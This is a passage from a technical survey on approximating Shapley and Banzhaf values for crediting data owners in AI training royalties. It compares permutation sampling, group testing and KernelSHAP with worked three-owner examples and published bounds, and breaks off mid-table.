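Jia and colleagues use permutation sampling as their baseline and state how many orders are enough for an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-approximation. The derivation starts from the range $r$ of the utility, the difference between its largest and smallest possible values. A marginal contribution is a difference between two utilities, so it lies between $-r$ and $r$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities lands far from its expected value. For one owner and $m$ orders, it gives

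$$\Pr\left[|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge t\right]\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{mt^2}{2r^2}\right).$$

The total error is at most $\varepsilon$ if every owner's error is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, so we set $t=\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. The probability that at least one of the $n$ owners misses this target is at most $n$ times the bound for one owner. Requiring that product to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

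$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2r^2n}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

Each order takes $n$ evaluations, not counting the empty coalition, so the total number of evaluations $T$ grows as $n^2\log n$. Doubling the number of owners roughly doubles the number of orders and doubles the length of each one.

The constants matter as much as the growth rate. In the three-owner example, with $r=9$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 9,300 orders, although about 190 would be enough given the actual spread of the contributions. The formula's estimate is so much larger because it uses only the range and has to hold for the worst utility function with that range. With 20 owners and the same settings, the formula requires 1.7 million evaluations. Exact calculation would take less work, since there are only 1.05 million coalitions. With 30 owners, the formula requires 4.1 million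 evaluations, while there are more than a billion coalitions.

These figures also hold $\varepsilon$ fixed as the number of owners grows. To keep a typical owner's error at a fixed percentage of the average value $v(N)/n$, the developer must shrink $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The number of evaluations in the guarantee then grows as $n^3\log n$.

### The range of a log-probability

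*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) notes that a classifier's accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so every marginal contribution to accuracy lies between −1 and 1. The royalty scheme's utility is instead the logarithm of the probability that a coalition's model gives the output. This utility has no fixed lower bound, because it falls by one bit each time the probability halves, and the probability can halve any number of times. Without a finite range $r$, the Hoeffding formula gives no number of orders.

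The developer can guarantee a floor on the utility by scoring a mixture weighted 99% to the coalition's model and 1% to the baseline model. The mixture gives the output at least 1% of the baseline's probability, so the utility can't fall below $\log_2 0.01$, about −6.6 bits. The lowest utility observed so far doesn't provide this guarantee, because a coalition outside the sample might score lower.

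But a floor changes the utilities and therefore the values, and the choice of 1% is arbitrary. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) tested how much such choices matter for individual data points. Shapley rankings were especially unstable when the scoring of small coalitions changed, because the Shapley value gives those coalitions a lot of weight. A floor would do the most harm if it mainly affected small coalitions.

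It is more practical to estimate the error from the sample itself. Mayer and Wüthrich give a central limit theorem for permutation sampling with reversed pairs. With enough pairs, the errors follow a bell curve whose width the developer can estimate from the recorded contributions. In their examples with four and ten players, the predicted widths closely matched those from repeated simulations. This method needs no value for $r$, but it gives an approximate error bar instead of a guarantee. A rare, very large contribution could also be missing from the sample.

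### What each evaluation contributes

Within one ordering, permutation sampling uses a coalition's utility in only two marginal contributions, those of the owner who just joined and the owner who joins next. In the order A, B, C, the utility of A and B together helps estimate the values of B and C but not A. Wang and Jia attribute the extra factor of $n$ in the bound to this limited reuse. With 258 owners, each new model helps estimate the values of only two. Group testing, covered in the next section, has a better bound because it uses each evaluation for every owner.

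Some models can also learn incrementally, so the developer can add B's data to a model already trained on A's without starting again. Jia and colleagues point out that one training pass then produces every model needed for an ordering. This reduces the number of full training runs from $O(n^2\log n)$ to $O(n\log n)$, although just as many models must be scored. If 258 owners have equal amounts of data, training every model in an ordering from scratch means processing 33,411 owners' worth of data, compared with 258 for one incremental pass.

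The saving is valid only if training on A and then on B gives the same model as training on both together. Neural networks generally don't behave this way, because later training can overwrite what the network learned earlier. The utility then depends on the order of training as well as on the coalition, so the developer is no longer estimating the Shapley value of a single function $v$. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* proves, however, that order makes no difference in the alignment methods it covers, because the sources' effects add up. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum at every stage.

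### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, made permutation sampling a common tool for valuing training data. They worked with supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a known label, and most of their players were single data points. They kept sampling orderings until the averages settled. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, reports their rule of thumb that this usually takes on the order of $n$ orderings. For 258 owners, that would mean about 66,000 evaluations. If each took an hour, a thousand machines could finish in under three days. However, the rule comes from small predictive models and carries no guarantee.

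Two shortcuts made the method practical. The first, truncated Monte Carlo, stops partway through an order once the utility is within a set tolerance of $v(N)$, and assigns every remaining owner a contribution of zero. Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on how much a model's score varies when they resample the test data, since smaller differences mean little.

Truncation adds a bias that sampling more orders can't remove. In the three-owner example, a tolerance of 2.5 would stop every order after two owners, because any two of them have a utility of at least 7. The average contributions over all six orders would then be 3.17 for A, 3.17 for B and 1.33 for C, instead of 3.5, 3.5 and 2. C loses a third of its value, while A and B lose about a tenth each, because A and B add little when they arrive last but C adds as much at the end as at the beginning. This is unfortunate for royalties, since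 truncation takes the most from owners whose work is unlike anyone else's.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) states that the tolerance limits the bias. This follows for the sum of all the values, because the credit missing from each order is the gap to $v(N)$ at the point of truncation. For a single owner, the limit holds only if no owner added after that point lowers the utility. Otherwise one owner could lower it sharply and the next could raise it again, and truncation would hide both changes. Even a small total bias can be large compared with an owner's small value. If 258 owners share a utility of 9, a shortfall of 0.5 equals the combined value of about 14 average owners.

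Ghorbani and Zou found that truncated estimates had correlations of 0.984 to 0.995 with exact Shapley values on synthetic sets of 4 to 14 data points, which were small enough for exact computation. On larger synthetic sets, they evaluated only the first quarter of each order, and the resulting ranking still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the one from complete orders.

The second shortcut, Gradient Shapley, trains on each data point only once. The model takes one step of gradient descent per point, and the point's contribution is the change in performance after that step. A whole order then takes a single pass through the data. How closely the results matched those of truncated Monte Carlo varied a lot:

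| Data and model | Correlation between the two methods |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1,000 points, logistic regression | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 points, neural network | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Breast cancer prediction | 0.86 |
| Skin cancer prediction | 0.77 |
| Clothing images with some wrong labels | 0.62 |
| Flower images with some wrong labels | 0.57 |

The main experiments tested whether the values identify useful and harmful data. Ghorbani and Zou mislabelled 600 of 3,000 spam-filter messages, 100 of 1,000 flower pictures and 100 of 1,000 clothing pictures. The mislabelled examples were mostly among those with the lowest values. Leave-one-out scores found them reasonably well for the flower pictures but did little better than random inspection on the other two sets. In another test, they trained models to predict breast and skin cancer from the records of 1,000 patients in UK Biobank,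 a large health database. Removing the patients with the highest values lowered accuracy, and removing those with the lowest values raised it.

An experiment with 22 UK health centres is closer to the copyright problem, because each centre supplied many patients' records and counted as one player. For colon cancer prediction, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that mismatches like this made the centre's records misleading for the general model.

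The centres' values also depended heavily on the type of model. Across ten cancers, the rankings from logistic regression had an average correlation of about 0.52 with those from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and 0.32 with those from a nearest-neighbour model. A developer could therefore alter the ranking of the payments by changing the model's design, even if the data stayed the same. Ghorbani and Zou say they do not propose paying people exactly according to these values.

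### Two training runs on the same data

Besides the sampling of orders, the randomness of training is a source of error, because it changes the utilities from run to run. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes between Shapley values that describe contributions to one particular model, with all the random choices fixed, and those that describe expected contributions to the models that training might produce. Wang and colleagues' royalty scheme uses the expected contributions. Fixing the random seed makes a calculation repeatable, but another seed would still give different payments.

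Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, measured the effect for an image classifier. They estimated the Shapley values of 20 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The variation between runs was much larger than the values. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. For leave-one-out scores, it was 0.001. Wang and Jia note that most earlier studies, including *Data Shapley*, used logistic regression with no randomness in training, so the problem could not appear in their results. They propose the Banzhaf value, another semivalue, as a more stable alternative.

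A single photograph is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues expect noise to matter less for larger owners, and evidence from image generators supports this, at least where the data matters a lot to the model. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) repeatedly retrained diffusion models on artworks after removing either the images with the highest attribution scores or an equal number of random ones. Removing the high-scoring images changed the models more, and more consistently. But a small owner's work has little to do with most outputs, so its marginal contribution is probably closer to the effect of removing random images.

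Some arithmetic shows how serious this could be for small owners. Suppose again that 258 owners share a utility of 9, so the average value is 0.035, and that the utility of a coalition varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. A marginal contribution compares two separately trained models, so its noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, four times the average value. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of owner $i$'s true contributions across orders and $\sigma$ is that of the training noise, the variance of the estimate is approximately

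$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx\frac{s_i^2+2\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Bringing the training noise alone down to a tenth of the average value would take about 1,600 orders, or more than 400,000 training runs.

Additional orders reduce this noise only because they involve new training runs. If the developer stores each coalition's utility and reuses it, the same error recurs whenever that coalition appears. If one lucky run overstated the utility of A and C together, their values would still be too high, and B's too low, after a million orders. With hundreds of owners, random orders seldom repeat a coalition, so most evaluations require a new training run. Under the formula, it is then better to train once for each coalition and sample as many orders as possible, because training each coalition several times reduces only the $\sigma^2$ term, while using the same number of runs for new orders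 reduces both terms.

Scoring more outputs doesn't solve the problem either. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the scores for all the outputs under study come from one training run, so their errors are correlated. If a run by chance learns one painter's style unusually well, then for every picture in that style, the developer will overestimate the utility of the coalition used in that run. Averaging over a million such pictures would estimate very precisely how well that run imitates the painter, but it wouldn't remove the error due to chance in the run.

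## Group testing: a better bound that did not win in practice

Jia and colleagues' group testing estimator uses each trained model to estimate every owner's value, while permutation sampling uses each model for only two owners. They proved that group testing needs about $n$ times fewer evaluations to reach a given accuracy, ignoring a logarithmic factor. In later comparisons, it has shown no clear advantage over permutation sampling.

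### From pooled tests to differences between owners

Group testing finds a few defective items among many by testing them in pools. A negative result clears every item in the pool, so well-chosen pools require far fewer tests than there are items. Jia and colleagues treat each owner as an item and each coalition as a pool. The result of a test is the coalition's utility, which is a number instead of a yes or no.

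The utility of one coalition doesn't reveal what any single member added. But two owners can be compared across many coalitions, because some contain only one of them and some only the other. The method relies on a formula for the difference between two Shapley values:

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})}{\binom{n-2}{|S|}}.$$

The formula compares the utility of a coalition $S$ when $i$ joins it with the utility when $j$ joins instead. It averages this difference over all coalitions of one size, then over the $n-1$ possible sizes. For A and C in the three-owner example, $S$ can only be empty or contain B. Alone, A has a utility of 6 and C has 2, a difference of 4. A reaches 7 with B and C reaches 8 with B, a difference of −1. The average is 1.5, which matches the difference between their Shapley values, 3.5 − 2.

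The algorithm estimates all these differences from the same random coalitions:

1. Draw a coalition size $k$ from 1 to $n-1$, with probability $q(k)=\frac{1}{Z}\left(\frac1k+\frac1{n-k}\right)$. The constant $Z=2\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\right)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Draw a coalition $S$ of that size, with all such coalitions equally likely, and evaluate $v(S)$.
3. For every pair of owners $i$ and $j$, record $Zv(S)$ if $S$ contains $i$ but not $j$, $-Zv(S)$ if it contains $j$ but not $i$, and zero otherwise.
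4. After $T$ draws, average the records for each pair to estimate $\phi_i-\phi_j$.
5. Find a list of values that adds up to $v(N)$ and whose differences all lie within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$ of the estimates.

Jia and colleagues chose $q(k)$ so that the expected record for each pair equals the difference in the formula. This makes very small and very large coalitions the most likely. With 258 owners, 8% of draws contain a single owner and another 8% contain all but one, while only about one draw in 800 contains exactly 129.

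With three owners, $Z=3$ and both sizes have probability 1/2, so each of the six possible coalitions has probability 1/6.

| Coalition drawn | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 6 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Record for A minus C | 18 | 0 | −6 | 21 | 0 | −24 |

The six records add up to 9, so the expected record is 9/6 = 1.5, which is the correct value. The same calculation gives 0 for A minus B and 1.5 for B minus C. The only values that have these differences and add up to 9 are 3.5, 3.5 and 2. In a real sample, the estimated differences are noisy and may contradict one another, so the last step allows a tolerance. Jia and colleagues call that step a feasibility problem because any list of values that meets the conditions is acceptable.

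### Where the bound comes from

A coalition gives a nonzero record for a pair only if it contains exactly one of the two owners, which has probability $2/Z$. If utilities lie between 0 and $r$, the record is then at most $Zr$ in size. Its mean square is therefore at most

$$\frac{2}{Z}\,(Zr)^2=2Zr^2.$$

Since $Z$ is roughly $2\log n$, this spread grows only logarithmically with the number of owners. Each estimated difference must be accurate to within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$, so the number of draws must be proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ times the spread. Requiring all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to meet this target at once adds another factor of order $\log n$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the total number of draws is therefore of order $n(\log n)^2$.

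Permutation sampling's bound, $n^2\log n$, is larger than group testing's by a factor of order $n/\log n$. Group testing needs slightly more samples, but each takes one evaluation instead of about $n$.

### The original experiments and the other shortcuts

Jia and colleagues compared accuracy on the iris data set, a small, standard set of flower measurements. Group testing gave values close to those from permutation sampling, which also served as the reference for the true values. They compared running times on 900 pictures of dogs and fish, adding duplicates to make larger sets, with a logistic regression trained on precomputed features. For large numbers of pictures, group testing was faster by several orders of magnitude. Neither experiment shows which method is more accurate for the same number of evaluations, which is the comparison that a developer with a fixed training budget needs.

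The same paper offers three other shortcuts, each of which needs a further assumption or gives up the guarantee.

- **Sparse values.** If only a few values differ much from the average, a technique from signal processing called compressive sensing can find the exceptions with about $n\log\log n$ evaluations. The proof also requires that adding data never lowers the utility. EuroParl's data did lower the utility for some texts in the royalty experiments, so this assumption fails there. Sparsity is doubtful too: for 1,000 handwritten digits, keeping only the 367 largest values left half of the total unexplained.
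- **Stable learners.** Suppose that removing one of $m$ training points changes the model's loss by at most $C/m$. No two values can then differ by more than $2C(1+\log(n-1))/(n-1)$, and giving everyone an equal share is a good approximation once $n$ is large enough. No training is necessary, but the result is useless for deciding whom to pay more. Jia and colleagues also note that stability is hard to prove for deep neural networks.
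- **Influence functions.** These use the model's derivatives to predict how its parameters would change if a training point were added or removed. They avoid most of the retraining, but the resulting values have no guaranteed accuracy.

### The dummy player and the 2023 bound

In their 2023 note, Wang and Jia tightened the analysis and simplified the algorithm. They added a dummy player who contributes nothing to any coalition. The dummy's Shapley value is zero and its presence leaves the other values unchanged, so the difference between an owner's value and the dummy's is the owner's Shapley value.

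This removes the feasibility problem, which could have many solutions and so made the output depend on the solver. It also reduces the number of differences to estimate from $n(n-1)/2$ to $n$. The estimates no longer add up exactly to $v(N)$, but this matters little for royalty shares, because the developer divides each estimate by their sum anyway.

The growth rate is unchanged, but the improvements in the constants still matter. The table gives the result of each published formula for 258 owners, with the same settings as for permutation sampling earlier: a utility range of 9, a total error of at most 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure.

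| Guarantee | Sufficient number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 399 million |
| Group testing, 2019 bound | 807 million |
| Group testing, 2023 analysis of the same algorithm | 231 million |
| Group testing with a dummy player | 35 million |

For 258 owners, the original group testing bound is therefore worse than the bound it was meant to improve on. With these settings, it is better only above about 600 owners, while the dummy-player version's bound is better from about 12 owners. But if each evaluation took an hour, 35 million evaluations would still occupy a thousand machines for four years.

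Wang and Jia also show that the algorithm reuses its samples less fully than it seems to. A coalition that contains both owners of a pair, or neither, always gives a record of zero for that pair. The fraction of draws that are informative about a given pair is

$$\frac{2}{Z}=\frac{1}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}},$$

or roughly one in $\log n$. It is two thirds for three owners but only 16% for 258, so about five draws in six contribute nothing to a given comparison.

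### Why permutation sampling keeps up

Wang and Jia report that four later studies of data valuation found no observable advantage for group testing over permutation sampling. One of these is their own *Data Banzhaf*, which used the dummy-player version of group testing. Their explanation is that permutation sampling measures marginal contributions directly, which greatly reduces the variance when $n$ is small.

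In the three-owner example, permutation sampling can complete 100 orders with 300 evaluations, which gives a standard error of 0.25 for A's value. Group testing with a dummy player has a standard error of 1.0 after the same number of evaluations. A's contribution in a single order is always between 1 and 6, but a single group testing draw can give A a record as high as 33, when the coalition is A, B and C, or as low as −29, when it is B, C and the dummy. These large positive and negative numbers have to cancel to produce the estimate of 3.5.

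Subtracting a suitable constant from every utility removes part of this variance without changing the expected result, because a draw is as likely to contain the owner without the dummy as the dummy without the owner. In the example, subtracting 6 from each utility reduces the standard error from 1.0 to 0.45, which is still nearly twice that of permutation sampling.

The comparison for larger $n$ depends on how much an owner's marginal contribution varies. If its standard deviation across orders is $s$, permutation sampling has a variance of about $ns^2/T$ after $T$ evaluations, since each order takes about $n$ evaluations and adds only one contribution to an owner's average. Group testing has a variance of about $2Z\,\overline{v^2}/T$, where $\overline{v^2}$ is the mean square of the utilities in the owner's records.

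With 258 owners and a typical coalition utility of 7, group testing has the lower variance only if $s$ is above 2.2, about sixty times the average owner's value of 0.035. If the developer subtracts a constant from every utility, and the utilities typically lie within 2 of that constant, the threshold falls to about 0.6. Most owners with overlapping data probably add far less than 0.6 to most coalitions. The theoretical bounds don't reflect this because the only property of the utility they use is its range.

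Random training noise affects group testing less than permutation sampling. If the utility of each trained model has a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the noise adds $2n\sigma^2/T$ to the variance of permutation sampling and $2Z\sigma^2/T$ to that of group testing, which is about 21 times less for 258 owners. Group testing could therefore be more accurate when training noise is much larger than the differences between coalitions. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the variance from drawing different coalitions would outweigh this benefit.

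### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons have not settled how group testing would perform on a generative model. Lee and colleagues tested it on an artificial game with 64, 128 and 256 players, where exact Shapley values are easy to calculate. Each method was allowed 20,000 evaluations to estimate the total values of four groups of players. Their own method, which estimates group totals directly, had the lowest average error. Group testing was also slow because it kept a table with a row for every evaluation and a column for every player, but that time would be negligible if each evaluation required fine-tuning an image generator. Lee and colleagues did not use group testing in their logo experiment.

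Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study how one owner's value changes as the number of owners, $n$, grows. They assume the other owners are independent draws from a common population and that the utility changes smoothly with the mix of data. The value then typically shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, so an estimate is useful only if its error shrinks faster.

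Tamine and colleagues give a sufficient condition for group testing, which is that the total error over all owners is small compared with $\log n/n$. Putting this into the $n(\log n)^2/\varepsilon^2$ bound gives a budget that grows faster than $n^3$. The condition is stricter than necessary for a typical owner, whose error is only part of the total. They left group testing out of their benchmark because its guarantee covers the whole list of values and does not give a simple budget for one owner.

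Better sampling also solves only part of the problem for image generators. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which concerns credit for contributors to text-to-image models, calls for more efficient sampling and less computation to evaluate each coalition. Group testing reduces the number of coalitions the guarantee requires, but it still needs a model for each one.

### The limits of sample reuse

The simplest way to reuse every evaluation for every owner would be to draw random coalitions and, for each owner, subtract the average utility of the coalitions without that owner from the average utility of those with that owner. Wang and Jia proved in *Data Banzhaf* that no way of drawing the coalitions makes this difference equal the Shapley value for every owner and every utility function.

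The three-owner example shows why. The utility of A alone has a weight of 1/3 in A's Shapley value and −1/6 in C's, a ratio of 2, ignoring signs. For the coalition of A and B, the weights are 1/6 and −1/3, a ratio of 1/2. A simple difference of averages cannot produce both ratios, because its ratio depends only on how often the draws include A and how often they leave out C, and is therefore the same for both coalitions.

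The proof does not rule out methods that take coalition size into account. One-for-All, which Lee and colleagues also compared, averages utilities separately for each size. For each size $s$, it takes the average utility of coalitions of size $s$ with the owner and subtracts the average utility of coalitions of size $s-1$ without the owner. For A, the differences are 6 − 0 = 6 for size 1, 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 for size 2, and 9 − 8 = 1 for size 3. Their average is A's Shapley value, 3.5. Every sampled coalition contributes to every owner's estimate, but the developer needs enough samples of each size. KernelSHAP also reuses its samples, but by fitting a single regression to all of them.

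### The Banzhaf value

Another way to get full reuse is to change the value being estimated. The Banzhaf value is the plain average of an owner's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other owners:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

To estimate Banzhaf values, the developer samples coalitions, including each owner independently with probability 1/2. The estimate for an owner is the average utility of the sampled coalitions with that owner minus the average utility of those without. In the example, the four coalitions with A have an average utility of 7.5 and the four without A average 4, so A's Banzhaf value is 3.5.

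This method needs on the order of $n\log n$ evaluations for a fixed total error, a factor of $\log n$ fewer than group testing, but the constants reduce the gain. For the 258 owners in the table, Wang and Jia's bound comes to about 27 million evaluations, compared with 35 million for group testing with a dummy player. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Wang and Jia measured how much the ranking of the values changed after each new batch of coalitions. The Banzhaf ranking settled much faster than the Shapley rankings from either permutation sampling or group testing. This shows that the Banzhaf ranking was stable, but not that it was close to the exact one.

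The Banzhaf value is also much less sensitive to training noise. In the experiment with 20 CIFAR-10 pictures, the average rank correlation between training runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values and 0.038 for Shapley values. The Banzhaf value is more stable because it weights all coalitions equally. With 20 owners, an error in the utility of a model trained on only one owner's data has a weight of 1/20 in that owner's Shapley value, but only 1/524,288 in their Banzhaf value.

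Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue tolerates more noise than the Banzhaf value before two clearly different players swap places in the ranking. The theorem concerns the worst possible pattern of noise, and they acknowledge that real training noise may be less damaging. A stable ranking can also be wrong. When they used the values to find deliberately mislabelled examples in 13 data sets, the Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight, equally well on one and worse on four.

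The main formal drawback of Banzhaf values is that they need not add up to $v(N)$, so they violate the efficiency axiom. They do add up in the original example, where owners interact only in pairs. If the full coalition had a utility of 12 instead of 9, the Banzhaf values would be 4.25, 4.25 and 2.75, which add up to 11.25. In general, when a gain requires a whole group of $g$ owners, the Shapley value gives each member $1/g$ of it, while the Banzhaf value gives each only $1/2^{g-1}$. For a group of ten, the Banzhaf values leave 98% of the gain uncredited.

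A developer can divide the Banzhaf values by their sum so that the shares add up to 100%, but this does not restore the missing credit to the owners who lost it. Suppose ten owners hold identical data that adds 10 to the utility whenever at least one of them is present, and an eleventh owner always adds 2. The Shapley value gives the ten owners a combined 10/12 of the royalty, or 83%. The Banzhaf value credits each of them only when the other nine are absent, which happens in one in 512 coalitions. Their combined value is about 0.2, so they get 9% of the royalty and the eleventh owner gets 91%.

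This is a milder form of the defect that makes leave-one-out scores unsuitable for royalties. One benefit is that an owner cannot gain by submitting the same data under several names. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that the Banzhaf value discourages such self-copying when additional data brings diminishing returns, but they add that it does not stop an infringer who contributes only copies of someone else's valuable data.

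## KernelSHAP for 258 painters: regression and cheaper retraining

KernelSHAP estimates every owner's Shapley value at once by fitting a single regression to the utilities of sampled coalitions. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, used it to value 258 painters' contributions to an image generator. They also replaced the training run for each coalition with a short round of fine-tuning, which made the study feasible but changed the utilities used in the regression.

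### Shapley values as a regression

Suppose the developer gives each owner a number $u_i$ and predicts a coalition's utility by adding up its members' numbers. When owners' data overlaps, no set of numbers predicts every coalition correctly. KernelSHAP looks for the numbers with the smallest weighted squared error:

$$\min_{u}\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq N} w(S)\Big(\sum_{i\in S}u_i-v(S)\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n u_i=v(N),$$

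$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that with these weights the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. They wanted to explain individual predictions, so their players were input features, and each evaluation ran a finished model instead of training a new one. They noted that econometrics already had an equivalent formulation.

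The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions because the denominator is zero, so the predictions for those two coalitions must be exact. The empty coalition's prediction is always zero, and the constraint, which is the efficiency axiom, ensures that the full coalition's prediction is exact.

Among the other coalitions, very small and very large ones get the most weight. With four owners, each coalition of one or three has a weight of 1/4, and each pair has a weight of 1/8.

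The reason lies in the Shapley formula, where $v(S)$ raises the Shapley value of each member of $S$ and lowers that of each outsider. The kernel weight is proportional to the gap between these two effects. In a coalition of one, a single owner receives the whole positive effect, and in a coalition of all but one, the owner left out receives the whole negative effect. In a coalition of half the owners, each effect is spread over many owners.

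In the three-owner example, all six weights are equal to 1/3, so the fit is an ordinary one. The constraint makes it easy to solve by hand. The three numbers must add up to 9, so predicting 7 for A and B together is the same as giving C the number 2. Each owner therefore has two targets, their utility alone and their leave-one-out score:

| | Utility alone | Leave-one-out score | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
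| A | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best fit to two equally weighted targets is their average. The averages add up to 9, as the constraint requires, and they are the Shapley values.

### The closed-form solution

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, KernelSHAP samples $T$ of them with probability proportional to $w(S)$. Because the sampling already accounts for the weights, each draw counts equally in the fit. The coalition sizes follow the same distribution as in group testing.

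Let $z_t$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks the members of the $t$-th sampled coalition $S_t$, and let

$$G=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T z_tz_t^\top,\qquad h=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T z_t\,v(S_t).$$

Each entry of the matrix $G$ is the fraction of draws that contain a given pair of owners, or a given single owner on the diagonal. Each entry of $h$ is the total utility of the draws with a given owner, divided by $T$. Writing $\mathbf 1$ for a list of $n$ ones, the solution is

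$$\hat u=G^{-1}\left(h-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^\top G^{-1}h-v(N)}{\mathbf 1^\top G^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right).$$

The term $G^{-1}h$ is the best fit without the constraint, and the rest of the formula corrects its total. If the draws in the example contain each of the six coalitions equally often, the diagonal entries of $G$ are 1/2, the others are 1/6, and $h$ is (3.5, 3.5, 3). The unconstrained fit is then 4.5, 4.5 and 3, which adds up to 12. The total should be 9, so the correction subtracts 1 from each owner's value, giving 3.5, 3.5 and 2.

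The same equations show why the method works for any number of owners. If $G$ takes its exact expected value, all its diagonal entries are 1/2 and all the others are equal. The difference between two owners' numbers then depends only on the difference between their entries in $h$:

$$u_i-u_j=Z\,(h_i-h_j),$$

where $Z$ is the constant from group testing. The right-hand side is the average group testing record for the pair, whose expected value is $\phi_i-\phi_j$. Numbers with the same differences and the same total as the Shapley values must be the Shapley values.

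### The biased version works better

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, pointed out that nobody had shown the sampled estimate to be unbiased. They proposed an unbiased version that uses the exact expected value of $G$ instead of estimating it, so only $h$ depends on the sample. By the equation above, its estimated differences equal those from group testing, so it has the same problem with variance.

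Suppose the first two draws in the example are A alone and A with B. The original version finds the only numbers that fit both draws and the total: 6 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. These are the marginal contributions in the order A, B, C. The unbiased version gives 12.5, 3.5 and −7. Its fixed $G$ is based on C being in half of all draws, so when C is in neither, C's estimate falls sharply. The original version uses the frequencies in the actual draws, which corrects for much of the chance variation in them.

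Covert and Lee compared the original and unbiased versions of KernelSHAP on four data sets, explaining 100 predictions in each. The unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. In repeated runs, the original's error came almost entirely from variance rather than bias, so they recommend the original.

They also found that drawing each coalition together with its complement, the owners it leaves out, made the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. In the example, adding the complements of the two draws gives four coalitions: A, B with C, A with B, and C. Fitting the regression to these four gives exactly 3.5, 3.5 and 2 for A, B and C.

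Mayer and Wüthrich proved that this always happens when owners interact only in pairs, once the sample contains $n-1$ suitably different coalitions and their complements. For 258 owners, that means 514 models, the same number that permutation sampling needs for one order and its reverse. They also showed that the original estimator can't be strictly unbiased, because there is always some chance that the sampled coalitions are too alike to determine a unique solution, for example if every draw is A alone.

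KernelSHAP is weaker than permutation sampling when owners form separate groups that don't interact with one another. Permutation sampling gives each group the right total after a single order. KernelSHAP does not, so sampling error from one group can affect another. In Mayer and Wüthrich's five-player example, KernelSHAP valued one of the two players who interact only with each other at −0.859 instead of −0.815, even after 100 draws with their complements. But in a ten-player example without separate groups, KernelSHAP was more accurate than permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations.

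### Knowing when to stop

Covert and Lee stop sampling when the standard error of every player's value is below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values. For the original version, they estimate the standard errors by fitting separate regressions to smaller batches of draws and scaling down the spread of the results. The scaling assumes that the variance falls in proportion to $1/T$, which they observed and Mayer and Wüthrich later proved for large samples.

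By the same relation, if the largest standard error is 5% of the gap after sampling 1,000 coalitions, reducing it to 1% should take 25 times as many, or 25,000.

This rule allows larger relative errors for small owners than for large ones. Suppose 258 owners share a utility of 9, and their values range from 0 to 1. The developer can stop at a standard error of 0.01, which is 1% of the top owner's value but nearly 30% of the average value of 0.035. The rule also estimates the error without guaranteeing it, although later work on KernelSHAP and on leverage-score sampling does provide bounds on the number of evaluations.

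Covert and Lee extended the regression to utilities that are partly random. One random evaluation per coalition is enough for the estimates to approach the Shapley values of the average utility, provided that $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(N)$ are averages. A developer could therefore train once for each sampled coalition and train the full model a few extra times. Any remaining error in $v(N)$ is split equally among the 258 owners' estimates.

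### Painters, celebrities and labellers

Lin and colleagues applied the original KernelSHAP to three diffusion models. Each contributor was one player.

| Contributors | Training pictures | Property of the model that earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 labellers | 10,000 small photographs | Inception Score of 10,240 generated pictures |
| 50 celebrities | 895 portraits | Variety among 1,024 generated faces |
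| 258 Post-Impressionist painters | 5,000 paintings | 90th percentile of the aesthetic scores of 50 generated pictures |

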